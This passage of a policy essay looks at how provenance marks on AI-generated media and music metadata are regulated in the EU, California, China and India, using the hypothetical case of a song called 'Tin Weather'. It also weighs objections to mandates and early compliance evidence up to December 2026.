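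The labelling rules also lack the compulsory reporting that lets The MLC calculate a match rate. They don't require platforms to publish how many files arrive with a provenance mark, how many of those get a label, or how many still have the mark when downloaded. Those three numbers would be more informative than TikTok's total of 3 billion labelled items, and a platform that already processes the files could probably collect them with little extra work.

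California law gives the public some access to provenance data. It requires large AI companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a picture, video or recording, and platforms will have to let users inspect the provenance data in a file. But people can only check one file at a time. They can't search all the files that have lost their records, the way Ruth can search The MLC's unmatched recordings for "Tin Weather".

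Congress offered streaming services legal protection in exchange for handing over royalties and data, and India has the nearest equivalent. Indian platforms already have legal protection and may lose it if they don't label synthetic posts. This gives them a strong reason to comply, but it may also encourage them to label genuine pictures as synthetic when they are unsure.

### Would the AI Act help songwriters?

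Etienne Valk argues in *Music Metadata Minefield* that the AI Act's transparency rules lack the practical, enforceable detail needed to connect music databases or to credit the people whose music AI systems use. He considers Article 50 and Article 53(1)(d), which requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. In his view, the Commission's template for these summaries and the first draft of the marking code did not fill the gaps.

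Suppose a company trains a music generator on "Tin Weather" and the generator produces a similar song. Article 50 would require a mark showing that AI made the new song, but the mark wouldn't have to mention Ruth, her publisher or her song's ISWC. The training summary might describe a large music collection without listing the songs in it. Ruth could learn that AI made the new song and still not know whether it drew on hers.

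Valk is right about music, but Article 50 has a different purpose. Kovalchuk reports in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026) that the Commission presents the rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. A simple AI mark can serve that purpose without naming a songwriter. Valk was also judging the first draft of the code, so some of his criticism may not apply to later versions.

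EU copyright law already encourages music companies to produce records about their works. Under the 2019 copyright directive, they can notify platforms of works to block and tell AI developers not to use their music for training. Martin Senftleben (2026) warns in *Improving music metadata* that these notices also send valuable data from the music industry to large technology companies, which may leave musicians more dependent on those companies.

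He proposes collecting the notices in one central, open EU repository and adding descriptions of the music and licensing information. The repository would depend less on goodwill than the Global Repertoire Database did, because owners who want to block copies or keep their songs out of training data already have a reason to send the notices.

A notice's weakness is that it can include only what its sender knows. Tom's distributor could list all six ISRCs for "Tin Weather" in an opt-out and still leave out Ruth. The repository would make both halves of the record easier to find, but somebody would have to pay to have them connected. Margoni and King's alternative leaves the data with its current holders, but they acknowledge in their abstract in the IViR collection that EU data-sharing rules conflict in places with copyright and trade secrets.

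### The case against mandates

A law against removing provenance records could endanger people, such as human rights workers, who need to delete details from a video. California handles this fairly well, because its ban covers data about the system or device but not data that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. Section 1202 likewise excludes personal information about a work's users. China's measures carry a greater risk, because the hidden marks include a number for the content, which an AI service's records might link to a person.

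Cost is a better argument for exempting small companies than for exempting large ones. A large platform already has engineers working on its image processing, and CoreLogic made a partial repair within months. A small website may depend on software it can't easily change. California's user thresholds deal with much of this problem. In 1998 Congress made similar allowances for broadcasters. They were not liable for dropping credits from analogue broadcasts if keeping them was technically infeasible or too expensive and they didn't intend to assist infringement.

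Critics also worry that a mandate could lock in a poor standard. Security researchers found flaws in the C2PA standard itself, and a law that required one version would make those flaws harder to fix. The EU and California avoid this by describing what a mark must do or referring to widely adopted standards, but companies can then comply using marks that other companies' software can't read. China has a compulsory national standard for labels in metadata, which should make the labels more consistent but slower to improve. A reasonable compromise would probably be to require platforms to read several named standards and let regulators update the list.

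The strongest objection is that people who want to deceive can use open-weight generators that never add a mark. Starting in 2027, California will forbid websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks, but the rule can't change copies people have already downloaded. A ban on malicious removal works only if investigators can find whoever did it. Kovalchuk concludes that transparency rules can't by themselves address the wider threats to European democracies.

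Although this is a good reason not to rely on marking to stop determined deceivers, it hardly justifies letting platforms delete the marks on everyone else's pictures. Law can also target harmful content directly. An EU ban on intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December, the same day the marking duty began to apply to older systems, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026).

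### Compliance up to December 2026

By 5 December 2026, Article 50's marking duty had applied to older generators for only three days. Indicator's two platform audits and Rijsbosch and colleagues' survey of image generators all date from before August, so they describe voluntary behaviour. They provide a baseline but can't show whether the law works. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, told Indicator that the platforms' poor results showed that nobody could take their voluntary commitments seriously. He has an interest in promoting legislation, but the results do support him.

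The deadlines may have led some companies to change their behaviour. Meta's stricter labelling rule began on 2 December, the day the EU's extra time ran out. The timing suggests a link, but Meta may also have been responding to poor audit results, and its rule applies to the people who post rather than to its generator.

California requires free detection tools, but most of the AI companies that Indicator checked in August had none. This is an early hint about compliance, but it doesn't establish that any of them broke the law, because some may have been too small for the Act to cover. California's ban on stripping provenance records doesn't start until January, so there can't be any evidence about it yet.

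China's rules have been in force the longest, and its internet regulator has included missing labels in a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. Counts of deleted posts or punished accounts from such campaigns show that officials are enforcing the rules, but they don't measure the share of AI content that carries a label. Indicator's audits didn't cover platforms inside China, and they weren't designed to measure the effect of India's rules.

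Researchers could use the Washington Post's simple test to check whether California's ban works. They would upload a file with a valid credential to each large platform in December and again in February, download it each time, and see whether the credential is still there.
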